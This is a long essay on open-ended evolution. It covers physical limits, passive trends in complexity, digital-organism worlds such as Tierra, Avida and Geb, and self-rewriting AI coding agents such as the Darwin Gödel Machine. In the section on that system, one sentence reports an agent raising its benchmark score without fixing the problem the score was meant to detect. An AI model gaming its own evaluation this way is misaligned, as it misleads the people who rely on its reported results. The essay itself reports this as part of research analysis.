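Physics limits some traits. If an animal became ten times as long, wide and tall without changing shape, its weight would rise 1,000-fold but the cross-section of its leg bones only 100-fold. Each square centimeter of bone would then carry ten times the load. Gravity also limits the height of trees, because leaves at the top must draw water up against it. The tallest living trees, at about 115 meters, are probably within 15 meters of the greatest possible height. Myriam Hirt and colleagues proposed in 2017 that very large animals use up their quickly available energy before they finish accelerating, which would explain why a cheetah outruns an elephant.

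The physical limit on an organism's size depends on how the organism is built. Jonathan Payne and colleagues estimated in 2009 that the volume of the largest organism has increased by about 16 orders of magnitude since life began. Most of the increase came in two bursts, each roughly a million-fold, one when complex cells appeared and the other when large multicellular bodies did. A single bacterium could never have grown to the size of a whale, but some descendants of single cells reached that size by evolving multicellular bodies.

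A search that scored organisms only by size would stall near the physical limits on size. Selection for reproduction need not stall there, because organisms can leave more descendants than their rivals in many ways. A tree that cannot grow taller may still reproduce more by resisting a fungus or attracting a new pollinator.

### Complexity without a drive toward it

Even where a quantity has risen over the history of life, selection may not have pushed it upward. Stephen Jay Gould made this argument about complexity in *Full House* (1996), with the example of a drunk who staggers at random along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. The drunk ends up in the gutter without heading for it, because the wall blocks the other direction. Life likewise began near a lower limit on complexity, since nothing much simpler than the first cells could live and reproduce. Random changes would then make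 some lineages more complex, while most living things stayed near the limit, as bacteria have.

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose each lineage starts at the wall and moves one step up or down with equal chance, except that it cannot pass through the wall. The average distance from the wall after n steps is about √(2n/π), which is 8 steps after 100 and 80 after 10,000. Average complexity rises forever although no lineage away from the wall is more likely to gain complexity than to lose it. (Because it rises as a square root, it would not count as unbounded under the definition of Bedau and colleagues.)

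McShea proposed ways to distinguish such passive spread from a driven trend:

1. Check whether the simplest forms disappear. If something drives all lineages upward, the minimum should rise along with the average, whereas under passive spread it should stay where it is.
2. Compare ancestors with their descendants. A driven trend should produce more increases than decreases.
3. Look at a group that began far from the minimum. Without a wall nearby, passive spread should carry its members in both directions about equally.

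Bacteria still thrive, so life as a whole looks passive by the first test. In the 1990s McShea applied the second test to mammal backbones, measuring complexity by how much an animal's vertebrae differ from each other, and found no tendency for descendants to be more complex than their ancestors. Skulls have tended to lose bones over the history of vertebrates, as McShea notes in the 2023 chapter. But the maximum number of cell types in animals has risen, so the answer depends on the group and on what "complexity" means. McShea lists only three of the many trends biologists have proposed as documented with measurements across all of life: body size, the rate of energy use per unit of mass, and the number of levels of parts within wholes.

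Gould's account best explains the overall trend, but it doesn't explain how any particular complex organ came to work. Selection may have favored each improvement to the eye in one lineage and the loss of eyes in another that moved into caves, and such gains and losses could balance out across all of life. Complexity may also tend to increase without selection. McShea and Robert Brandon argue that the parts of an organism accumulate different accidental changes and so become less alike unless selection prevents it. By their measure, this makes the organism more complex, though it doesn't necessarily function better.

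If complexity spread passively, reproduction was the fixed criterion throughout but did not consistently favor complexity. This would fit Lehman and Stanley's view of what evolution optimizes.

### Physics as a constraint

Physical laws do not rank organisms the way a search objective ranks every candidate. An elephant and a bacterium obey gravity equally. Physical laws make some organisms impossible and determine how much energy the others need to move, grow or keep warm. These energy needs affect which organisms leave the most descendants. For example, a streamlined fish meets less water resistance and so uses less energy to swim, which may help it to escape predators and breed. Physics thus helps to determine which traits aid reproduction in a particular place, but the ranking is still by reproduction.

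Fixed laws also allow far more proteins than life could have produced. Proteins are chains of amino acids, of which living things commonly use 20 kinds, so there are 20^100, or about 10^130, possible chains of 100. Earth has roughly 10^30 cells. If each had made a new protein every hour for four billion years, they would have made about 3.5 × 10^43, or fewer than one in 10^86 of the possible proteins. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so it could not hold one copy of each.

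This number overstates the room for novelty, because many different proteins do the same thing and many others do nothing useful. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak searched about six trillion proteins, each with a stretch of 80 random amino acids, for any that would stick to ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy. They estimated that about one in 10^11 did. There are about 10^104 possible stretches of that length, so about 10^93 of them would perform this one task.

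But organisms consist of many proteins that interact with each other and with other organisms, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, distinguishes theoretical open-endedness, which would require possibilities that never run out, from effective open-endedness, which requires only more possibilities than a search could visit in the lifetime of the universe. López-Díaz and colleagues describe biological evolution as open-ended in the effective sense. That seems right for forms, but it is harder to say whether it also holds for kinds of function, since nobody knows how to count them.

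### Proposals that physics gives evolution a direction

Some scientists think physics does more than constrain evolution. The physicist Jeremy England proposed dissipation-driven adaptation, which applies to matter that continually receives energy from an outside source, such as chemicals in sunlight. This matter can absorb energy, use it to change shape and release it as heat. The more heat a change releases, the less likely the reverse change is. Releasing ten times kT, where kT is the typical energy of random molecular motion, makes the exact reverse about 22,000 times less likely (e^10). Changes that release a lot of heat therefore tend to persist, and over time the matter may come to look well suited to absorbing energy from that source.

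England's mathematics also gives a minimum for the heat that anything must release when it copies itself. The minimum depends on how fast the thing grows and how durable it is. This links physics to reproduction, but the minimum is a constraint rather than an objective, because heat release doesn't rank organisms. A hibernating bear releases less heat than an active one and may survive the winter because of it. A forest fire releases heat much faster than the forest did, but it leaves no offspring that inherit its variations.

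Driven matter also need not end up releasing as much heat as possible, and some driven systems settle into states that absorb little energy. England has presented Darwinian evolution as a special case of a broader physical process, not as something his theory replaces. The theory may help explain how lifelike chemistry began before heredity. Once heredity exists, a type spreads by leaving more copies, whether it releases more or less heat than its rivals. McShea observes that one can say nature "values" entropy, the physical measure of disorder, but only as a metaphor for what natural processes consistently promote. The fossil record also shows little sign of a steady push. *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative* describes a net rise in diversity with long interruptions, including a plateau in marine animals from the early Devonian to the late Permian, and says that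 diversification depends on ecological conditions.

Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and colleagues proposed a different direction in 2023, in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*. Their "law of increasing functional information" covers minerals and stars as well as life. It holds that a system's functional information increases if many of its possible configurations undergo selection for one or more functions. To measure functional information, one finds the fraction F of all configurations that perform a function at least as well as a given one, and then computes:

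functional information = −log₂ F

If one random protein in 10^11 binds ATP, a protein that does so has about 36.5 bits of functional information. Proteins that bind ATP more tightly would be rarer and so would have more.

The amount of functional information depends on which function one chooses. Spiegelman's RNA gained functional information for rapid copying, as the law predicts, but lost all its functional information for infecting bacteria. Wong and colleagues can answer that the law applies only to functions under selection, which in the test tube meant copying. But the law then amounts to little more than the claim that selection for a function tends to produce configurations that perform it well. Even that can fail, as in the population of cooperators, where selection halved average reproduction.

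Wong and colleagues also propose that nature selects for persistence and for the generation of novelty. If selection for novelty were a general law, novelty would be something like a hidden objective. When conditions change, a lineage that produces new forms may outlast one that doesn't. But sharks and ginkgoes have persisted for hundreds of millions of years with fairly little change in form, and many groups that readily produced new forms have died out. Nobody can yet calculate F for most forms of life, so it is hard to test whether functional information has risen across the history of life.

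### Possibilities that nobody can list in advance

The count of proteins assumes that one can state the possibilities before evolution explores them. A physicist predicting the path of a planet likewise states the possible positions and speeds before applying the laws of motion. In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012), the mathematicians Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil and the biologist Stuart Kauffman argue that a biologist cannot begin this way, because the things that matter in biology are functions and niches, and evolution creates new ones as it goes.

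Their main example is the swim bladder, a gas-filled sac that lets a fish float at a chosen depth and that, on their account, evolved from the lungs of earlier fish. Selection favored the sac because it helped the fish, but once it existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live inside it. Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for the things one step away from what already exists, and each step changes which further steps are available. On this view, nobody could have listed all the uses of a lung before swim bladders evolved, just as nobody can list every use of a screwdriver.

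Packard and colleagues report that Steen Rasmussen and Paolo Sibani draw a similar distinction between optimization, which searches a fixed set of possibilities, and expansion, which enlarges the set. If life expands the set, the size of 20^100 is not what matters, because a search could go through every item on a fixed list and still not have considered what each could be used for.

The swim bladder and the worm, however, are both arrangements of atoms that the laws of physics allowed long before any fish existed, so in one sense the possibilities never grew. The arrangements that life could reach did change, as did the descriptions a biologist would find useful. Under Taylor's scheme, a novelty is transformational if it forces an observer to add a new concept, such as flight, to their initial terms. The classification therefore depends heavily on the description, and an observer who began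 with a richer set of concepts would classify the same event differently.

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman could reply that biology needs a list of functions, which a list of arrangements of atoms does not provide. This seems right, but it supports a more modest conclusion than the title of their paper. Laws could still govern what happens even if nobody can list the functions in advance, just as storms obey the laws of physics even though forecasters cannot predict next year's. López-Díaz and colleagues cite proofs that open-ended evolution requires undecidability, meaning that no single procedure could always answer certain questions about the future. Those proofs concern systems with infinitely many possible states, so they do not apply directly to a finite planet.

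A designer's scoring formula can refer only to properties that someone thought to measure, but selection for reproduction could favor swim bladders, and later the worms living inside them, without anyone first listing useful functions.

### What a single history can support

Lenski could restart any of his twelve flasks from frozen samples, but nobody can rerun the history of life. Gould imagined "replaying life's tape" from some point in the distant past. *Replaying Evolution* (Blount, 2017) explains that he expected a very different living world to result, because small historical details have large effects. Vermeij thinks that inventions as useful as photosynthesis, seeds and even language would appear again, though at other times and in other forms. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) describes how both could be partly right. Selection can repeatedly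 produce the few best solutions to a problem, while the order in which mutations arise can cause lineages to evolve differently.

Convergence is the nearest thing to a replay in nature, but it happens within one history. The 65 origins of C4 photosynthesis are separate trials of how a plant might adapt its photosynthesis, but they don't test whether life produces plants. If some early accident, such as the origin of complex cells, made most later novelty possible, all the lineages that benefited from it count as one trial.

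People can also only find themselves on a planet whose history led to people. If life arose on a million planets, always with reproduction as the criterion, and stayed microbial on all but one, the only scientists would live on that one and would find billions of years of invention in their fossils. Scientists would find the same thing if half the planets had such histories. Earth's record is therefore good evidence that a fixed criterion can lead to great novelty, but we can learn very little from it about how often this happens.

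The bias affects some of the evidence more than the rest. Humans could not have existed without complex cells or backbones, so any human observer was certain to find them. Octopuses, orchids and most C4 plants are on other branches of the tree of life, and their new traits were not needed to produce an observer. These traits suggest that novelty on Earth was not confined to one lucky lineage, though they still depend on whatever early accidents made complex life possible.

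The Sun is slowly growing brighter and will probably make Earth too hot for most life in about a billion years. Novelty on Earth is therefore almost certainly bounded in the strict sense, whatever the criterion. The record supports a weaker claim than unbounded novelty: new forms have kept appearing for about four billion years and no final limit is yet apparent, although the rate of basic innovation may have fallen in some groups. A second, independent history of life would be more informative than any number of further fossils. If astronomers found many planets where life had stayed microbial for billions of years, the most likely conclusion would be that reproduction under fixed laws permits great novelty but seldom produces it.

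## Digital organisms that copy themselves

Only one history of life is known, but programmers have built many software worlds in which programs copy themselves. Copying errors create variants, and the variants that leave the most copies spread. The rules never change, so these worlds have the fixed criterion and fixed laws that the argument from evolution attributes to nature, and researchers can watch them for thousands of generations. Most produce a burst of novelty and then stall. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* quotes an early report of this problem by Conrad and Pattee, who concluded from their own simulated ecosystem in 1970 that variation and natural selection might not be enough.

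### Tierra and its parasites

Ray's 1991 system, Tierra, started with one hand-written program in a block of empty computer memory. The program copied itself into another part of the memory, one instruction at a time, and both copies then did the same. Once the memory was full, the system removed older programs to make room for new ones. The programs competed for memory and processor time without anyone scoring them.

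The programs in Tierra evolved to copy themselves faster, as Spiegelman's RNA did. Parasites also evolved. A program could search a neighbor's code and run it, so a mutant that had lost its own copying instructions could use a neighbor's. Ray's original program was 80 instructions long, and a typical early parasite had only 45. Like the RNA parasites in Ichihashi's droplets, these programs could not multiply without hosts. Resistant hosts evolved next, followed by hyperparasites, which exploited the parasites to reproduce.

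Then each run stalled. New variants still appeared, but they were neutral, meaning they reproduced no better or worse than the programs they replaced. Counting programs could easily miss the stall. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* notes that tens of thousands of different programs can descend from a single ancestor in Tierra, but that is weak evidence of novelty if they all survive and reproduce in the same few ways.

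### Rewards for logic in Avida

Charles Ofria, Titus Brown and Christoph Adami built Avida in 1993 on the model of Tierra. Unlike Tierra, Avida gives programs extra processor time for solving logic problems that the experimenters have chosen, and the extra time lets them copy themselves faster.

In 2003 Lenski, Ofria, Robert Pennock and Adami used Avida to study how a complex feature evolves. The feature was EQU, a function that compares two strings of bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The programs had only one logic instruction, NAND, which outputs a 0 only where both inputs have a 1. A program needs at least five NANDs to compute EQU. The experimenters also rewarded eight simpler functions, which need one to four NANDs. The reward doubled with each additional NAND required.

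EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations where the experimenters also rewarded simpler functions, and in none of the 50 where they rewarded only EQU. If rewarding simpler functions had made no difference, the chance that all 23 successes would fall in the first group is about 1 in 230 million. No particular simpler function was essential, because populations reached EQU by different routes. Some routes included mutations that were harmful when they first appeared.

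Critics of objectives can point to the 50 failures, because a reward for EQU alone gives a program no credit for any of the steps that lead there. But the 23 successes can't be attributed to reproduction alone, since the nine rewards are a designer's objective added to it. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* describes the drive toward complexity in this study as engineered into the environment. The list of rewards also ended at EQU, so programs earned nothing for going beyond it.

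But reproduction was the criterion in all 100 populations, so the programs that left the most copies spread. The two groups differed in how many ways programs could speed up their reproduction in their environment, and this difference was enough to determine whether anything as complex as EQU evolved.

### Geb and the activity statistics

Bedau and colleagues devised activity statistics, which add up how long components such as genes or families have lasted. Researchers can use them to compare these worlds with the fossil record. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Bedau applied the statistics to several models, including Tierra and John Holland's simulated ecosystem Echo, and found no unbounded activity in any of them.

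Geb was the first artificial world to pass the test. Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* describes it as a 20-by-20 grid that holds up to 400 agents. Each agent has a neural network built according to its genes. The network receives signals from neighboring agents' networks and controls five actions: mating with the agent in front, killing it, turning left, turning right and moving forward. An agent dies only when another agent kills it or a newborn takes its square, so all selection comes from what other agents do.

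In every run, the first species to dominate turned in tight circles while trying to mate and kill at the same time. Its members kept each other moving with signals from their networks. Agents then evolved that detected these signals, turned toward the source and attacked. Later species differed from both, but Channon could not work out how they behaved.

Channon tested Geb by tracking the parts of genes that agents used to build their networks. Each run had a neutral shadow, in which chance replaced selection. Shadows gradually drift away from the population they are meant to match, so in a stricter version of the test Channon reset the shadow every 1,000 steps. Channon also required the median activity of the gene parts to keep rising, because a single gene that never disappears can raise the average forever. Fifteen of the 20 runs passed, three effectively died out, and in the other two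 the only surviving species stopped reproducing.

In this result, "unbounded" refers to growth in how long components have lasted, because limits on the number of agents and neurons also limit how many different components Geb can contain. In the fossil record, the number of families kept growing, but their average age showed no lasting rise. Suppose a world has 51 components, of which 26 are never lost and 25 are regularly replaced by newer useful ones. Its median component age rises forever and new components keep arriving, so it could pass the test even though more than half of it never changes. Nature also keeps old genes, including some that people share with plants. But Geb's score is better evidence that new genes kept becoming useful than that agents kept doing new things, which nobody could observe.

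Channon also cites Stout and Spector, who tried and failed to fool the test with systems plainly unlike life. Their failure supports the test. They concluded that a system can keep innovating without losing its gains only if its fitness function is "always changing", and that no simple function was likely to achieve this. Reproduction may be an exception, because its form is simple and only its content changes.

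De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) got a more typical result in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, which examined a world of agents that eat each other and inherit traits such as speed and lifespan. Total activity seemed to grow without limit in 8 of 20 runs. But after they subtracted the activity that random selection would have produced, no run passed, and new activity was almost always zero. They judged the curves by eye. They also counted each value of a trait as a gene, so counting species instead might have given a different result.

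### Evolution without a fitness score

Evolution can also stop producing new variants when organisms have no score to maximize and only have to survive. In one experiment in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, small neural networks occupied a row of 32 cells. Each had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and died if the pole tipped too far. At every step, each living network had a chance of placing a mutated copy of itself in an empty neighboring cell. After about 300 organisms, one appeared that never dropped the pole. Its descendants filled the row and no organism died again, so there were no empty cells for new variants.

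Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, tried to find out what a richer world needs if it is to keep evolving without fitness scores. Its agents have genomes of variable length and pay an energy cost that rises with length, so that doubling a genome multiplies this part of the cost by about 2.8. Three mechanisms take the place of a score:

- Selection enforces fixed limits on resources and compares agents on energy efficiency, gathering of resources and stability of interactions. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one.
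- A regulator adjusts how strict the limits are, to keep 70 to 90 per cent of the population viable.
- An archive stores a range of genomes. The system thins out dominant lineages and puts stored genomes back into the population when novelty falls too low.

Sharma's first experiment consisted of 12 runs of 10,000 generations, during which external fitness was removed in stages. A run counted as active if the median share of genetic changes lasting more than 500 generations was at least 10 per cent. Seven of the 12 runs were active, a better result than each of four comparison methods, including random search and novelty search. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 30 and 83 per cent.

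Sharma measured complexity by how well a computer could compress a description of the agents' expressed traits. In all seven active runs, it levelled off between 140 and 155. Novelty can continue after complexity levels off. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* describes ten distinct body forms in one population of digital cells, and finds that novelty, complexity and adaptation were only loosely related and sometimes diverged. But Sharma does not report that new forms kept appearing in Genesis after complexity levelled off.

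The second experiment tested whether agents could get past the ceiling by altering their surroundings, as trees and photosynthesis did in nature. Agents could now release a chemical that outlasted them. The chemical accumulated around them in ten runs. In ten sham runs, agents used the same energy to release it, but no chemical appeared. Each run lasted 50,000 generations. The complexity of the agents' actions was 0.068 in both groups, so they apparently did not respond to the chemical.

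Their trait complexity was also the same in both groups, at 0.00. Sharma does not explain why this measure, which had reached 140 to 155 in the first experiment, was zero in the second. The agents in the second experiment were therefore far below the ceiling they were supposed to break. The result shows that a lasting chemical did not help these agents, but it is poor evidence about whether altering the environment can raise a ceiling.

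Sharma then added a mechanism that protects new kinds of agents from immediate competition. In two short trials of 500 generations, real and sham populations began to differ in genome size and number of species. Sharma treats this as a lead and is running a larger test.

### Hidden objectives in Genesis

Genesis has no single fitness score, but some of the mechanisms used instead may contain objectives of their own. The regulator is the least likely to contain one, because it is designed to hold one population-wide number steady and doesn't rank agents. It could still favor some agents indirectly, for instance if stricter limits are hardest on those with long genomes. As printed, its formula would also tighten the limits when too few agents are viable, making the shortage worse, unless the rate constant is negative.

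The archive comes closer to being a hidden objective. It acts against lineages because they are common and restores genomes when the population lacks novelty. In effect, it works against reproductive success and favors being different, much as novelty search does.

The comparison on three measures is the clearest case. Sharma chose the measures, and they help to decide which agents survive. They do not rank every pair of agents, since one may be more efficient and the other better at gathering. But engineers routinely use this kind of comparison to optimize several things at once, such as the cost and weight of a bridge, so Genesis still had several objectives after it removed the single score.

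When Sharma removed either the regulator or the archive, the share of runs that failed also rose, from 42 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Genesis is therefore good evidence that evolution can continue without a single score, but not that it can do so without steering by the designer.

### Self-copying programs from random code

People wrote the first programs in Tierra and Avida to copy themselves. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) tested whether self-copying could arise by itself, without any reward for copying. The experiment began with a "soup" of 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes each. In the main programming language used, ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, some of which copy a byte from one place to another. In each round, the computer paired strings at random, joined each pair end to end and ran it as one program, which could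 overwrite parts of itself. The computer then separated the two halves and returned them to the soup.

Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. They were rarely present at the start, since only 3 of 1,000 runs that lasted 128 rounds had a takeover. Without mutation, they took over in about half of the runs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying programs arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other, rather than through mutation or a lucky starting string.

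A follow-up from the same team casts doubt on that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognizes a self-copying program even if it dies out before spreading. In a similar version of the language, the soup went through an average of 5 million programs before the first self-copier appeared. Drawing strings at random took 29 million, but only 450,000 when about half of the bytes were instructions. The researchers chose this mixture themselves, but the result shows that interaction is not an especially powerful way of finding self-copiers, although they need it to spread. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), John Koza had already found that random search could produce self-copying programs in another language, Lisp.

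Nobody had to write a selection criterion into the soup. Once a program can copy itself, programs that get copied become more common, so reproduction becomes the criterion. This makes it hard to run a search with no criterion at all, at least in a world where things can copy themselves.

The soups have not shown open-ended evolution either. In one version on a grid, a single self-copier took over, and its descendants later diverged into slightly different kinds that kept competing. In another, the self-copiers kept changing but remained broadly similar, and very short ones hardly changed. No self-copiers arose in a language named SUBLEQ, where the shortest one the researchers managed to write was 60 bytes long, or in a variant that needed only 25 bytes. Yet when they placed a hand-written self-copier in a soup of either language, its copies often took over quickly. The criterion could operate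 in SUBLEQ, but the available instructions made self-copiers very unlikely to arise.

### Too few ways to interact

Transformational novelty is one of three kinds that Taylor distinguishes, and together they help to describe what the software worlds lack.

| Kind of novelty | What it requires of the observer | Example in a world of virtual creatures |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Nothing new | A limb of a length not seen before |
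| Expansive | A new description that uses existing concepts | Walking on legs, where creatures had only slithered |
| Transformational | A new concept | Flight, where creatures had only moved on the ground |

A world is open-ended in one of these senses if it keeps producing useful novelty of that kind. Taylor argues that the usual ingredients of evolution explain only the exploratory kind. If organisms do not interact and the conditions for reproducing never change, a population climbs to a nearby fitness peak and stays there. If organisms change the conditions for each other, for example through arms races, the population can keep changing, but only among forms the world already allows. Expansive and transformational novelty depend on what organisms are made of and on the laws of their environment.

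Tierra's programs could do little to each other beyond finding, reading and running a neighbor's code, which made parasites and resistance to them possible. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* adds that programs in Tierra and Avida cannot form food chains, because they make offspring without collecting materials, cannot remove instructions from a neighbor's code and leave no waste. In Lenski's flasks, by contrast, growing bacteria released acetate that another lineage could feed on.

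This explanation also fits the RNA experiments, in which the RNAs branched into several lineages only when they regularly met parasites. But Geb still had a ceiling on complexity at any given size, even though all its selection came from other agents. More kinds of interaction are probably necessary for lasting novelty, but there is little reason to think they are sufficient.

### Fixed building blocks

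An organism in Tierra consists of code in the shared memory and a virtual processor that runs it. The organism copies only its code, and the system gives each offspring a standard processor. Organisms therefore could not evolve a different kind of processor, just as Ichihashi's RNAs could not alter the machinery that the experimenters supplied. When Kurt Thearling and Ray wanted organisms that ran several processes in parallel, they had to program that ability into the system.

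Natural building blocks have properties they were not selected for. The lungs that became swim bladders, for example, also made fish lighter in water. Taylor calls a component like this a bridge between domains, in this case breathing and floating. In most software worlds, a component has only the properties that a programmer gave it. Real hardware has other physical properties that evolution can use. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to build an oscillator from real transistors, and one of the resulting circuits unexpectedly worked as a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

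How parts combine also matters. Connecting batteries end to end just produces more voltage, but a chain of amino acids can fold into an enzyme that does something none of them could do alone. Taylor thinks combinations like the enzyme can open up new possibilities even if the set of parts stays fixed.

Sharma interprets the plateau in Genesis differently, and suggests that fixed physical laws may be unable to support open-ended evolution. Sharma next plans to let 100 worlds with different laws compete to sustain complexity. But the history of life conflicts with the general claim about fixed laws, because the laws of physics did not change as life evolved. Taylor's explanation seems better, namely that nature's physics and chemistry always contained the extra possibilities and organisms gradually found ways to use them. Changing the laws might still help a world whose laws allow few possibilities.

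### Small worlds and short runs

Software worlds also have tiny populations. Geb holds at most 400 agents, and Avida's largest populations had reached about 12,000 when *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* was written. By comparison, Ichihashi's droplets started with about six billion RNA molecules.

In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon tested how grid size and the number of neurons allowed per agent affect complexity. He measured complexity as the number of different genes involved in building an agent's network. Increasing either one alone raised the complexity of the most complex agents only up to a ceiling. When Channon increased both together, complexity kept rising over the whole range tested, up to an 80-by-80 grid and 160 neurons. *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) cites this work as evidence that computing power partly limits what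 artificial life can produce.

However, the rise was logarithmic, so each doubling of scale added about the same amount. If doubling the length of the grid and the number of neurons added two genes, adding 20 genes would take ten doublings, and the final grid would have about a million times as many squares. Channon concludes that reaching complexity comparable to nature's will almost certainly require a world in which complexity grows faster with scale. Larger computers alone are therefore unlikely to get Geb to that level.

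The runs may also have been too short, which is harder to rule out. Sharma's first runs lasted only 10,000 generations, and Lenski's citrate-using bacteria appeared much later than that. But Tierra's programs had only neutral changes left, so a longer run would help only if some rare combination of those changes made a beneficial one possible.

### Whether the criterion sets the limit

*Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (Stepney, 2025) lists open-ended adaptation among the requirements for life and finds that no virtual system yet meets them all. Nature differs from the software worlds in its interactions, building blocks, size and age, so comparing the two cannot show which of these differences matters most.

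Tierra and nature both have fixed laws, and in both the criterion for success is leaving more copies. Tierra stalled, while nature has kept producing new kinds of organisms for about four billion years. A factor they share cannot by itself explain this difference. Removing a designer's objective is therefore not enough to make a search open-ended, and when a search with an objective stalls, the objective may not be the cause.

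This does not show that fixed objectives never limit novelty. None of the 50 Avida populations rewarded only for EQU came close to evolving it, but EQU did evolve when other rewards were added. Also, if a world stalls early for lack of good building blocks, we cannot tell whether its criterion would have stopped it later. A fair test would run a world many times with a fixed objective and many times without one, but that world would have to be rich enough to keep producing novelty, and nobody has built one yet.

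## Self-rewriting AI agents scored by benchmarks

Programs in Tierra and Avida changed through random copying errors. Engineers have since built evolutionary systems in which a language model writes the changes. Several of these systems evolve self-rewriting agents, AI systems that edit their own code, prompts or tools and keep some of the changes. The agents are ordinary Python code, so in principle they could become any program, whereas Tierra's organisms could not change their processor. Tierra's organisms multiplied by copying themselves into free memory, but the designers of self-rewriting agents write a rule that chooses which agents produce the next versions. The rule usually relies on a benchmark, a set of automatically scored tasks.

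### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite would help. For real AI systems such proofs are practically impossible. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system starts with one coding agent, a short program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The model itself never changes, but the code around it does, including the tools, the instructions and the order of steps. Each round works as follows:

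1. Choose parents from the archive, which at first contains only the original agent.
2. Show a second language model the log of a task that the parent failed. This model proposes one general improvement to the parent's code.
3. Have the parent make the change in a copy of its own code, which creates a child.
4. Test the child on a coding benchmark, starting with ten tasks and adding more if it passes.
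5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Then return to step 1.

The test in step 5 is a minimal criterion, since any child that can still edit code gets in, however low its score. Ranking happens in step 1, where every agent in the archive has a weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solves, and n is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. An agent that solves half of the tasks and has four such children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. An agent that solves 20 per cent and has no children has a weight of 0.047, so it is almost half as likely to become a parent. If neither had children, the stronger agent would be about ten times as likely as the weaker one to become a parent.

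The benchmark score takes the place of success at reproducing, because it largely determines how many offspring an agent can expect. The second factor reduces an agent's chances of having another child each time it has one. Zhang and colleagues call this a "novelty bonus", but it depends only on the number of children. An exact copy of an existing agent would get the full bonus until it had offspring of its own. Novelty search, by contrast, measures how differently a candidate behaves from others.

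Agents also stay in the archive permanently, so a lineage that has fallen behind can have offspring again many rounds later. This is as if Lenski's frozen bacteria could return to the flask at any time.

### Gains, and runs with parts removed

The researchers ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, where agents try to fix real problems reported in open-source software, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 per cent for the original agent to 50 per cent for the best one. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The gains came from agents learning to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace one piece of text without rewriting the whole file, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

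The researchers also tested which parts of the system mattered by running versions without them. The Polyglot scores below come from a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always branches from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always continues from the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

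Without an archive, the agents made almost no progress, because one bad change handicapped every later version. Keeping the archive but always branching from the best agent recovered 16.7 of the 27 points lost on SWE-bench. Branching from weaker agents too recovered the other 10.3. Two ancestors of the winning SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, just as some routes to EQU in Avida passed through harmful mutations. This partly supports the critics of objectives, since the search did better when it did not always follow the score, but the score was still used to rank every agent.

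The Polyglot result is probably not due to chance, since three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The SWE-bench experiment is harder to repeat because a single run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

A benchmark score is a measurable proxy for what the designers want, which here is programming skill. One way to check a proxy is to test agents on tasks they did not evolve on. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot, twice the original agent's share. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench, while the original agent solved 19.0 per cent. The agent that evolved on Polyglot transferred less well, and raised the newer model's Polyglot score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. In a side experiment, one agent raised its score without fixing the problem that the score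 was supposed to detect.

These are all measures of performance, and the paper has no separate measure of novelty. The discoveries it describes made agents better at a job they already did, so Packard and colleagues would call them performance innovations. They were new to the lineage, but programmers already knew them. Text editors, for example, have had search-and-replace for decades. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system ties self-improvement to a "single objective" and suggest that the tasks could evolve along with the agents, "as in true open-ended processes".

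Some later systems keep the benchmark but use it differently. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates a whole clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants. *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system uses the clade's performance to estimate whether the lineage is worth continuing. A mediocre agent with excellent descendants can therefore rank highly, which helps preserve the stepping stones that Lehman and Stanley say objectives discard. But the descendants are still scored on benchmark tasks, not on how many descendants they have.

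### Agents that rewrite how they improve

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents solve programming tasks, and rewriting themselves is also programming, so an agent that gets better at the tasks should also get better at rewriting itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that an agent that got better at writing poetry would not get better at editing its own code as a result. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relied on a hand-written prompt for proposing improvements, which its agents could not edit. A hyperagent combines the part that solves tasks and the part that rewrites code in one program, and it can edit both, so it can also change how it rewrites itself.

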